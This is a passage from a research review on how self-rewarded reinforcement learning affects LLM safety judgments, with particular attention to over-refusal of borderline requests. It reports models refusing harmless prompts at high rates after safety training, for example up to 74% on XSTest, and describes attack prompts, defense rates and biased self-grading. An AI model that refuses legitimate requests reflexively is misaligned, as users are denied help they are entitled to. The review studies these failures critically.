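The written reasoning often made the verdict look less settled than it was. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. To test whether a switch mattered, the researchers sampled 100 responses from the trace before it and 100 from the trace after it. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect on the verdict. The rest usually moved it in the direction the text suggested.

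These results weaken the argument about turning points. If a verdict is nearly settled after a fifth of the trace, narrowing the rest of the reasoning can remove few chances to change it, though narrowing at the start could matter more. Some of the requests may have been easy, however, and deciding those early isn't a mistake. The timing also differs between models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal signal for refusal drops sharply only in the last few tokens of the reasoning.

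Ri and colleagues also found that two safety training methods that used a model's own traces reduced the number of switches, including those that affected the verdict. Two methods that used traces from elsewhere largely preserved the switches that affected the verdict. This is the closest safety evidence for a loss of turning points, but the methods used supervised examples or preference training, so it doesn't show what self-rewarded reinforcement learning would do. Fewer switches also don't necessarily mean worse verdicts.

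### Entropy and confidence

Some systems could use a model's confidence to decide which requests need a closer look. For example, an operator might generate five responses to each request and have a person review the request if the verdicts differ. A model whose five verdicts always agree would never trigger that review.

Jin and colleagues provide evidence from mathematics that confidence becomes less informative as entropy falls. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They varied the training to see what affected entropy, and sampled 64 responses to each test question. The scores below are percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

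| Training setup | Final entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| One update, only 616 similar problems | 0.024 | 45.1 | 69.6 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Four updates, upper clipping ε raised from 0.2 to 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Four updates, lower clipping ε raised from 0.2 to 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Four updates, no tokens with negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
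| Four updates, no tokens with positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

The researchers identify three factors behind the changes in entropy: the clipping limits, the number of updates per batch and the diversity of the training problems. The evidence for diversity is the weakest. Entropy was 0.029 after training on 616 randomly chosen problems and 0.024 after training on 616 similar ones, so most of the drop in entropy came from using fewer problems rather than from their similarity.

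Tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of collapse, because most were already likely. Across the table, entropy varies about sixtyfold, while pass@1 varies by less than 3 percentage points.

Jin and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability per token and compared it in correct and incorrect responses. Before training, confidence was generally higher in correct responses. GRPO raised it in both and narrowed the gap, which made confidence less useful for spotting errors. An entropy penalty made the problem worse, and an entropy bonus reduced it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also became more confident after GRPO, with a smaller gap.

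This is weaker than showing that confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the typical token probability rises from 0.80 to 0.98 in correct responses and from 0.60 to 0.96 in incorrect ones. The gap in log-probability shrinks from 0.29 to 0.02, partly because probabilities can't exceed 1. If the values also vary less from one response to the next, a cutoff between 0.96 and 0.98 might still separate the two. Jin and colleagues say entropy collapse is closely associated with miscalibration, where confidence is a poor guide to correctness. Their evidence is that four training settings ranked in a similar order on both.

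Even without further training, a model can be almost as confident in a dangerous answer as in a correct one. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly. Across 34 models answering without reference material, average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient.

Larsen's results suggest that disagreement between responses carries some information about hard cases. On average, 99% of the responses to a self-harm request gave the same verdict, compared with 57% for a copyright request, where the boundaries of harm are less clear. However, Larsen assigned the categories by keyword, and there were only 15 self-harm requests. Training that narrows the range of responses could erase the difference in agreement.

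### When each user sees one response

The strongest reply to these arguments is that a user normally sees only one response, and a single trace can weigh many considerations even if every other trace is just like it. The model that gave all three reasons in every response to the tablet question is an example.

No vote takes place in ordinary use, so this reply largely answers the two arguments about voting there. Those arguments still apply when a system samples several responses, and in self-rewarded training, where votes set the rewards. The reply also depends on the trace left after narrowing being rich in reasons. Rewarding a match with the majority verdict doesn't ensure this, because a trace with one reason gets the same reward as a trace with six if both reach the same verdict.

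The argument about turning points still partly holds, because it concerns what happens within a single trace. A trace could weigh every consideration in a fixed order without any uncertain forks, but Ri and colleagues' results show that the considerations written in a trace often don't affect the verdict. A detailed trace is therefore good evidence of careful judgment only if changing the relevant facts also changes the verdict.

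The argument about confidence still applies, but only where a person or program uses confidence to decide which cases to review.

Safety studies have tested parts of all four arguments: whether verdicts vary, whether voting helps, whether reasoning changes the verdict and whether confidence separates good answers from dangerous ones. Only Ri and colleagues' comparison of training methods measured one of these before and after training, and it didn't isolate the effect of narrowing the model's outputs. A direct test would narrow the outputs of several versions of a model by different amounts, keep the rest of training the same, and compare the versions' judgments on borderline requests.

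## Self-rewarding applied to safety

Researchers have applied all three kinds of self-reward (confidence, agreement and self-grading) to safety. Others let the model write its own safety examples but use an outside program to select them. Most of this work measures how often models refuse clearly harmful requests, and only some of it also measures how often they refuse harmless ones, which matters more for borderline cases.

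### Confidence as a safety reward

In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues use a model's confidence as a safety reward, in a method they call Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning (SIRL). The method relies on refusals having lower token entropy than harmful answers, a difference they measured in four safety-trained models with 1,000 attack prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy was 0.477 for refusals and 1.161 for harmful answers. They attribute the difference to safety training, which gives a model a lot of practice with a small set of refusals, while harmful answers are unfamiliar to it.

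The reward for a response is the negative of its average token entropy, the same reward that He and colleagues tested in mathematics.

GRPO then compares four rollouts for each prompt. Suppose one rollout refuses a harmful request with an entropy of 0.48 and three comply with an entropy of 1.16 each. The refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. A confidence reward can therefore strengthen a minority verdict, whereas a majority vote would have rewarded the three harmful answers.

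However, the entropies of refusals and harmful answers overlap. If both followed normal distributions with equal variance, the reported effect sizes would imply that a random harmful answer has lower entropy than a random refusal about 24% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 34% for Llama-3.2-3B. These comparisons also pool responses to different prompts, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt.

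The researchers trained on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and discarded its responses and labels. The abstract gives the number of prompts as 15,000, while an appendix describes a pool of 20,000. The reported models trained for 30 updates with a batch size of 512, or 15,360 prompts, which may explain the difference. Although the prompts had no labels, choosing them from a safety dataset was a form of outside guidance.

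The table shows defense rates, the percentage of harmful requests that a model refused under attack, averaged over 20 kinds of attack. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

| Model | Before training | SIRL | DPO | External reward model | Supervised examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3 | 99.1 | 98.2 | 87.8 | 88.3 |
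| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 96.0 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7 | 98.7 | 97.5 | 93.0 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 86.6 |

SIRL had the highest defense rate on every model, even though the other methods used outside supervision. It was less reliable when attackers adapted their prompts to the trained model. Against one such attack, the Llama models still refused every time, but the Qwen models' defense rates were between 71% and 89%.

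Two controls support the idea that entropy provides the safety signal. Reversing the reward to favor uncertain responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B's defense rate from 84.3% to 72.1%. Random rewards gave a rate of 85.2%, so the training procedure alone doesn't explain SIRL's gain. Rewarding low perplexity, another measure of confidence, raised the rate to 98.7%, almost as high as with SIRL.

The researchers also varied β, the coefficient of the KL penalty. At 0.0001, the defense rate reached 99.7%, but scores fell by 5.6 points on a reasoning benchmark and 3.7 on a coding benchmark. They suspect that the model had overfitted to refusal patterns. They chose 0.001, which gave a defense rate of 99.1% and preserved reasoning and coding ability. Raising β to 0.005 gave the best general scores and a defense rate of 98.3%, while raising it to 0.01 reduced the defense rate to 93.6%.

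The penalty probably slows the shift towards refusal more than it limits its eventual size. Under the formula for the best policy, a reward gap of 0.684 multiplies the odds of a refusal by exp(0.684/β), which is e^68 even at the largest β the researchers tried. The formula is only a loose guide to GRPO, but it suggests that stopping after 30 updates did much to limit the shift.

### Refusals of harmless questions

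*Safety Instincts* does not test for over-refusal in its main experiments or appendices. All 100 of the underlying test requests were harmful, so a model that refused every request would have a perfect defense rate. One of the scoring methods counted any response that began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" as a successful defense.

The paper contains some indirect evidence. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general conversation where the original models scored 50, the SIRL models scored between 47.7 and 51.9, while the models trained with DPO scored between 31.7 and 45.9. The SIRL models therefore can't have been refusing ordinary requests very often. But ordinary requests rarely look dangerous, so these scores are weak evidence of how often the models refuse borderline ones.

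Shen and colleagues also report that the model began to over-refuse as training went on. Its scores on mathematics problems first rose, then fell as it grew more conservative and occasionally refused harmless questions. In an appendix, they add that training beyond 30 updates brought little extra safety and a greater risk of over-refusal. They recommend early stopping or a suitable KL penalty. To decide when to stop, someone still needs examples of harmless requests that the model should answer.

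In one of the paper's examples of a successful defense, an attack program generated a prompt asking for a theoretical account of bribery in university admissions for a sociology paper. The original model described the process in general terms, while the SIRL model refused in one sentence. Informed people would disagree about whether the refusal was correct or a failure to help with legitimate research.

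During training, token entropy fell faster and more steadily under SIRL than under an external reward model. This is weak support for the second link, that self-rewarding narrows a model more than external rewards do, because SIRL directly rewards low entropy and a model that refuses more often will have lower token entropy anyway. The experiment didn't count the different verdicts or reasons a model gave, so we can't tell from it whether the model's judgments became less varied.

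### When a confident refusal is wrong

Shen and colleagues argue that confidence rewards suit safety even if, as critics worry in mathematics, they only reinforce what a model already knows. They consider this desirable in safety because a good model should have strong and consistent intuitions about harm, whereas mathematics calls for new solutions.

This is persuasive for clear cases, such as a user who plans to drug a flatmate, where new ways of reasoning are unnecessary. If the model already refuses with confidence and attackers can only push it into an unfamiliar answer, strengthening the refusal is a sensible defense.

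The argument assumes that the model's more confident verdict is the right one. But the researchers say refusals are confident because the model has practised them, and that practice could make it refuse just as easily when a request only looks harmful.

Suppose four rollouts for the bare question about sleeping tablets have these invented entropies:

| Response | Token entropy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
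| Refuses with a familiar phrase | 0.5 | +1.65 |
| Gives the label's limit | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| Asks why the user wants to know | 1.0 | −0.55 |
| Weighs several possible situations | 1.1 | −0.99 |

The refusal gets the highest reward although it helps neither the careful patient nor the worried parent. The most considered response gets the lowest, because weighing several situations creates more points where the text could continue in different ways. SIRL's figures come from attack prompts, so real entropies on harmless requests might follow a different order. But if they follow this one, the reward cannot correct the mistake.

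Borderline cases can also require new solutions, somewhat as mathematics does. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that a model facing an ambiguous prompt should look for harmless interpretations instead of refusing by default. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, learned to reason through risky lines of thought and still give a safe answer. The paper reports that SEAR balances safety and refusal better than other open models of its size and type. A confidence reward would favor a harmless interpretation only if the model was already likely to produce it.

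### Majority votes on harmful requests

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) studied how majority-vote rewards affect refusals. They used Zuo and colleagues' method to train five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems mixed with harmful requests from one of three attack collections. They then measured how often each model gave harmful answers to held-out requests from the same collection.

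In 12 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, the model initially gave harmful answers less than half the time. Training lowered that rate in 11 of them and left the other at 1%. In the remaining three, where most answers were harmful at first, the rate went from 82% to 94%, from 90% to 88% and from 74% to zero. Khattar and colleagues conclude that the method reinforces whichever behaviour is dominant. Their results support this well for refusals but not for harmful answers.

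They suggest that the difference arises because the program uses the last token of each response as its vote, and refusals tend to end in the same way while harmful answers end in many different ways. In the case that went from 74% to zero, about 17 of 64 responses to a typical request would have been refusals at the start. If those 17 ended alike and the other 47 ended in different ways, the refusals would win the vote.

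The same thing could happen on a borderline request. If five of eight responses to the tablet question were useful but ended differently, and the other three were refusals ending with the same apology, the refusals would win the vote even though most of the responses helped. This is an inference, because the experiments concerned harmful requests and mathematics, but it follows directly from how the program counts votes.

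Training on one kind of prompt also affected how the models answered other kinds. All five models improved less in mathematics when the training included harmful requests, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell to zero in one run. The smallest Llama model often wrote that a question was a classic problem with the answer 0. When the researchers added harmless instructions instead, three models became more likely to comply with harmful requests. These effects fit Ding's idea of a preference that many prompts share, although the study didn't test that explanation.

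### Grading against written principles

Self-grading could avoid some of these problems because the model evaluates what a response says. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer against a written principle and rewrites it. It then trains on its revised responses, according to a summary in *RISA* (2026), a paper on correcting refusals. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of responses using the principles, and its choices train a separate preference model that supplies the reward.

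Constitutional AI is only partly self-rewarded, because people write the principles and a separate preference model, trained on the model's judgments, provides the reward. The principles can specify that a model should avoid needless refusals as well as harm, which a confidence reward can't do. But the model still has to judge how a principle applies to a particular request.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2024) uses the model being trained as its own grader. In each round, the model writes several responses to a prompt and scores them. DPO then trains it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest-scoring one, and the updated model writes and grades the next set. Better judgment can improve the training data, but errors in judgment can also spread from one round to the next.

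The scores are often too coarse to separate good responses from bad ones. *IPO* (2025) tested the grading method, which uses a scale from 1 to 5, on pairs where one response was known to be better. Models often gave both responses the same score, and smaller models did especially badly. If two different approaches to a contested request both score 4, they can't form a training pair. Training would then depend more on requests where the responses get different scores.

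### Does a model favor its own answers?

Self-preference is a tendency to judge one's own answers more generously than they deserve. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria prevent it. They used criteria that a program could check, so they knew when a judge was wrong. Their measure is

self-preference ratio = rate of wrongly passing one's own failures / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

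A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a coding benchmark, most of the 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. GPT-5 judged 97% of all criteria correctly, but its ratio was 20, so its few errors were heavily in its own favor. On a test of following instructions, nearly all the ratios were above 1, but only two significantly.

The study also used medical conversations from HealthBench, where the criteria leave room for judgment. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. The bias was stronger for criteria on communication and emergency referrals than for those on accuracy. It was also stronger for negative criteria, which deduct points for bad behavior. Safety rules often take this form. However, Llama 4 Maverick rated itself more strictly than it rated other models.

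*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it. The effect was no weaker without the written criteria, and persisted for seven of the eight judges. Together with Pombal and colleagues' results, this suggests that better-written principles won't remove self-preference.

Some earlier reports probably exaggerated self-preference. A judge that can't solve a question may favor its own wrong answer, but it may have favored the same answer from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by comparing how a judge voted on its own answers and on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in previous findings remained statistically significant, though these accounted for about 90% of the total measured self-preference.

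Studies disagree on whether stronger models are fairer judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found less bias in the larger ones. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models favored their own answers more, but often because those answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge favors its own worse answer, persisted on questions the judge itself answered badly. This suggests that in borderline safety cases, a model that wrongly refuses may also fail to see what is wrong with the refusal.

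The last paper also found that writing out long reasoning before a verdict reduced the harmful bias, but Pombal and colleagues saw no benefit from greater reasoning effort on the instruction-following test. Extra reasoning is therefore not a reliable fix.

These studies compare a model's answers with other models' answers, but in self-rewarded training all the rollouts usually come from the same model. If the grader adds one point to every rollout's score, the group average also rises by one point and GRPO's advantages don't change. Self-preference would distort training only if the grader favored some of its rollouts over others. That could happen if it gave higher scores to responses in its most typical style, which would further narrow the model's range of responses. The studies show that self-grades are biased, but they don't test whether the bias reduces diversity.

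### Preferred and rejected answers grow alike

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found a more direct sign of narrowing. They ran the self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the model's preferred and rejected responses. Over four rounds, the average score gap between the two shrank ninefold, and the model's internal representations of them became more similar.

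A DPO update depends on the difference between two directions of change, one that raises the probability of the preferred response and one that raises the probability of the rejected response:

update ∝ (1 − σ(r̂)) × [∇ln π(preferred) − ∇ln π(rejected)]

Here r̂ measures how far training has already shifted the model towards the preferred response, σ maps it to a number between 0 and 1, and ∇ is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises a log-probability fastest. The researchers prove, under a smoothness assumption, that the difference in brackets approaches zero as the representations converge, which leaves the loop less and less to learn from. GRPO, by contrast, magnifies small differences in score, so a self-grading model could keep receiving large updates from distinctions that mean little.

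Wang and colleagues attribute the convergence to a loss of diversity after reinforcement learning, but they cite other studies for this and didn't count distinct responses. Better training could also close the gap by improving the model's worst answers. To preserve the contrast, they take rejected responses from the original model when those score lower, and preferred ones from a temporary, further-trained copy when those score higher. A model trained this way won 29.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding. These results concern general conversation, where a shrinking gap may be harmless, but on a contested request it could mean that the model no longer produces two positions to compare.

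### Own words, outside filter

A model can write its own safety training responses without supplying the reward. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) started with separate lists of harmful and harmless prompts. An instruction before each harmful prompt told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. The model then wrote its own reasoning and refusal. It answered the harmless prompts without the instruction. Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, discarded responses it judged unsafe, and the model trained on the rest.

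This is supervised training with an outside filter, so it doesn't test self-rewarding. Its appeal is that it changes the model as little as possible. If r is the distribution of training responses and α is the share of the model's own responses that pass the filter, then

KL(r ‖ original model) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ filtered model)

The filtered model is the original with unacceptable responses removed, as in Dymetman's analysis of binary rewards. If half the original's responses pass the filter, the KL divergence from the original is at least −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats. Training on another model's responses increases this divergence unless that model's acceptable responses have the same distribution as the original's. The refusal instruction also increases it if it changes the relative probabilities of acceptable responses.

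The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. The first column of figures is the average percentage of harmful responses on three benchmarks. The second is the percentage of harmless prompts refused on XSTest, a benchmark of requests that sound dangerous but are safe.

| Source of safety responses | Harmful responses | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.0 | 0.4 |
| Fixed refusals with no real reasoning | 18.1 | 37.6 |
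| Reasoning from a larger model | 18.3 | 6.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.6 | 1.2 |

The methods also differed in their prompts and other settings, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the responses. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) supports the general pattern in models that handle images as well as text, where safety data from outside teachers made attacks much less successful but increased over-refusal. ThinkSafe's harmfulness scores may be somewhat too favorable, because the same classifier filtered its training data and scored the results. A different classifier measured over-refusal.

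Lee and colleagues ran a comparison that is relevant to SIRL's familiarity argument. They removed ThinkSafe's refusal instruction, sampled five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of passing, while one that it handles safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance. Training therefore mostly repeated what the model already did well. On Qwen3-8B, the combined score for harm and over-refusal worsened slightly from 19.6% to 21.3%, whereas ThinkSafe lowered it to 4.5%. The model's existing knowledge was useful, but in this setup the model needed an outside instruction to use it. Unlike this setup, SIRL contrasts safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt.

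Reasoning in the refusals often helped too. Removing it from the training data worsened the combined score from 29.5% to 44.4% on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, though the score improved slightly on the smallest Qwen model. The researchers didn't measure how varied the reasoning was, but they found that the original models could predict ThinkSafe's training text much better than text from other sources. Predictable text may be close to the model's usual range of responses, but it may also be repetitive, so this doesn't show that ThinkSafe preserved diversity.

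*Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) trained models only to check the safety of their own answers. The models then wrote safer answers to several unfamiliar attacks and stayed competitive on XSTest. This is encouraging for self-grading because it suggests that practice in judging can improve what a model writes, but it doesn't show that an untrained judge provides a sound reward.

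### Training on both sides of the line

Others who use ThinkSafe's recipe won't necessarily get its low rate of over-refusal. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, adapted the recipe to political persuasion. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for manipulation or propaganda but answer factual questions about the same political topics. They call their method *boundary-aware self-distillation*, where self-distillation means training a model on its own responses.

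A single attempt at generating a refusal failed for 20% of the harmful prompts. The original recipe drops such prompts, which may be the hardest ones. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the failure rate to 0.2%. After four training passes over the resulting refusals, the model refused 84.8% of harmful political requests, up from 9.5%. Harmful responses on broader benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 2% to 74%.

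This model would look like one of the safest in the literature if it were judged only by its refusals of harmful requests. SIRL's defense rates therefore need to be paired with a test on harmless requests. SIRL may not over-refuse to the same extent, since the training methods and data are very different.

Adding examples of harmless requests reduced the damage. With answers from an existing dataset, the model refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced those answers with the model's own, after using a classifier to check that they weren't refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.2% and harmful responses rose modestly. Either the new source of answers or the added check could have caused the improvement, since both were introduced together.

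The researchers then wrote pairs of requests on the same subject, one harmful and one harmless. Adding such harmless requests to the training data cut wrongful refusals on 1,539 new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how bad each error is, and the researchers describe where to draw the line between answering and refusing as a choice about values that has to be made for each deployment.

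Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of information. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses training prompts with an outside label, "harmful" or "harmless". It rewards refusals of harmful prompts and penalises refusals of harmless ones, while a separate model rewards helpful answers to harmless prompts. The label lets the reward distinguish between equally confident refusals of harmful and harmless requests, which SIRL's reward cannot do. This works less well for the bare question about sleeping tablets, because the right label depends on the user, about whom the model knows nothing.

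## Stock refusals and borderline requests

Safety-trained models often refuse different requests in nearly the same words. This does no harm when a user plans to drug a flatmate, but a model that has learned to give the same refusal to anything that looks dangerous may also refuse a careful patient who asks about sleeping tablets. Several studies are relevant to this possible case of the third link, from narrower outputs to worse safety judgments. Their models learned from supervised examples, preference pairs or outside judges, not from self-rewards.

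### A few openings for every refusal

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models and compared the first five words of the responses. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of responses to harmless instructions and more than 20% of responses to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Self-BLEU, which is higher when responses are more alike, was above 0.5 for refusals and below 0.5 for ordinary responses.

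These figures compare responses to different prompts, so they come closer to measuring template collapse than a loss of variety among rollouts for one prompt. A model could open every refusal the same way and still respond to the bare tablet question in several ways. Some repetition is also expected, because the harmful instructions all call for a refusal while the harmless ones call for many different answers.

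Zhang and colleagues tested what a model learns from a stock refusal by training Llama-3-8B on harmful instructions paired with one of three kinds of response: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a safe response specific to each request. They scored the model's outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Within about 100 steps, the model reproduced both fixed sentences almost perfectly, even for harmful instructions it hadn't trained on. It had learned when to produce a fixed sentence, and the sentence's content made little difference.

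The request-specific responses scored much lower, but this comparison is less informative because a good explanation needn't match the wording of the reference. A second test avoids that problem by measuring the gradient, which shows how strongly a training example pulls on the model's parameters. For four harmful prompts, its size was 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for the unrelated sentence, 26.2 for a fixed refusal with an explanation and 7.3 for the request-specific responses. A stock explanation was therefore still much harder for the model to absorb than a response that fitted the request. The researchers note that the test can't separate the effects of length, relevance to the request and familiar wording.

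### Refusals that last longer

Zhang and colleagues' method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), trains a model on responses that explain what is wrong with the particular request and steer the user towards something safer. They trained three models on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions, then on 10,000 more harmless ones, much as a developer might adapt a model to a new task. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

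| Model | Fixed refusals, after safety training | Fixed refusals, after further training | NEST, after safety training | NEST, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |

NEST produced fewer harmful responses than fixed refusals at both measurements on every model, but part of its final advantage came from starting with fewer. On Qwen, harmful responses rose by 30 points with NEST and by 26 with fixed refusals. The increase differed greatly between the two methods only on Llama, where it was 26 points with NEST and 38 with fixed refusals.

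The result was clearer after further training on school mathematics. The Llama model trained on fixed refusals kept about a quarter of its refusals, dropping from 60.6% of the AdvBench requests to 16.2%, while the NEST model kept about half, dropping from 67.7% to 34.2%.

NEST's varied, request-specific refusals lasted longer than fixed ones, but they didn't improve the model's handling of borderline requests. On the harmless prompts in XSTest, the Llama model refused 9.6% after NEST and 9.2% after training on fixed refusals. On the unsafe prompts, it refused 75.5% and 76.0%, respectively. These differences are within the classifier's variation of about 1 point. The model already refused fewer than 10% of harmless prompts, so it had little room to improve, and the result doesn't rule out a benefit for models that refuse too much.

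### Templates and wrongful refusals

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher over-refusal. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three safety datasets. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, STAR-1 has reasoning based on written policies, and R1-ACT has reasoning with a set structure that includes judging whether the request is harmful. They also trained on just ten examples from each dataset. Both columns of results are percentages, and the first averages three benchmarks.

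| Training data | Examples | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 0.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5 | 50.2 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 48.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4 | 50.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 69.8 |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4 | 18.8 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 56.2 |

Ten examples were enough to make the model refuse most harmful requests and about half or more of the harmless ones. Xie and colleagues read the responses and found that the models trained on DirectRefusal and STAR-1 relied heavily on phrases from their training data, such as "I should not answer this question". They conclude that fixed templates lead to over-refusal and low lexical diversity.

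Their evidence for low diversity is weaker than the evidence for over-refusal. The overlap scores they cite compare the trained model's answers to mathematics problems with the starting model's answers. Low overlap shows that the model writes differently than before, not that its responses are less varied.

The R1-ACT results also suggest that over-refusal may have a different cause, the lack of harmless requests in the training examples. All ten examples were harmful, so none showed the template leading to a helpful answer. The full dataset uses the same template but also includes requests that are judged harmless and then answered. Over-refusal was a third as high after training on the full dataset as after training on the ten examples.

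The researchers' main remedy was to have the model rewrite the training examples in its own words. With DirectRefusal, this raised average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks from 18.5% to 48.7%, but lowered the safety score from 99.5% to 96.3%. Average accuracy before safety training was 57.8%. Familiar wording therefore protected general reasoning, which is different from judging borderline requests well.

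*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly by replacing a single stock refusal in the training data with 15 versions in different tones, while keeping the explanation that accompanied each refusal. The models then answered more of the harmless requests that looked harmful, but they answered still more when trained on the explanations alone. Repeated wording therefore accounts for only part of the over-refusal.

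### When the harm has to be inferred

Stock refusals could also fail by missing harm that a request doesn't state openly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful aims stated in one place with the same aims spread over several passages. In the tablet example, one passage might mention the tablets and another the flatmate's drink, while the final question mentions neither.

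SafePATH and STAR-1 are safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In tests, neither fulfilled any of the directly stated aims. When the model had to infer the aim, SafePATH gave a safe response 82.3% of the time and STAR-1 55.0%. The original model refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, while SafePATH refused 41.2% and STAR-1 36.4%.

Greater caution would explain the rise in over-refusal, but it should also have led the models to miss less of the hidden harm. Both versions did improve on the original model, which responded safely to 72.0% of stated aims and 34.2% of inferred ones. That gap of 38 points existed before the safety training. SafePATH narrowed it to 18 points, while STAR-1 widened it to 45. The two versions over-refused at similar rates, so a model's over-refusal rate doesn't show how well it recognizes harm that it has to infer.

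These aims are clearly harmful once someone puts the pieces together, so they aren't borderline cases. But they still test the ability to judge a request by its context rather than its most alarming words, which borderline cases also require.

When Fu and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a larger model, GPT-oss-120b, from low to medium to high, the share of safe responses to inferred aims rose from 27.0% to 64.6% to 80.4%. Ri and colleagues had found that verdicts on simpler requests were nearly settled after a fifth of the reasoning, but later reasoning may matter more when the relevant facts are scattered. A stock refusal learned as a reaction to certain words would do little to help a model find those facts.

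### Formatting and trigger words

Training with a safety reward can teach a model to react to certain words in a request. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with GRPO, using GPT-4o as an outside judge. The model's average defense rate on three sets of harmful requests rose from 46.4% to 99.9%. Its average refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests also rose, from 1.7% to 74.3%.

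The researchers attribute the failures to two *shortcuts*, or superficial cues that predict the right response during training. One is sensitive vocabulary, such as "exploit", which also appears in harmless questions about computer security. The other is the formatting template, the markers a chat program puts around the user's message. Removing these markers without changing the requests lowered the defense rate by an average of 6.5 points after GRPO and 12.8 after supervised training. Safety training didn't always cause this weakness. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 13.8 points without the markers before safety training and 13.5 after GRPO.

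Liu and colleagues describe three phases of GRPO training:

1. In the first 40 steps, reward and over-refusal rose quickly, and the model came to depend more on the template.
2. From step 40 to step 100, dependence on the template fell but over-refusal kept rising, which the researchers interpret as a shift towards trigger words.
3. After step 100, rewards were close to their maximum and the training signal became very weak.

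The last phase is expected, since GRPO gets no signal from rollouts that all earn the same reward. If all the prompts are harmful, a model can reach this point by refusing everything, and the reward will then not teach it to answer harmless requests.

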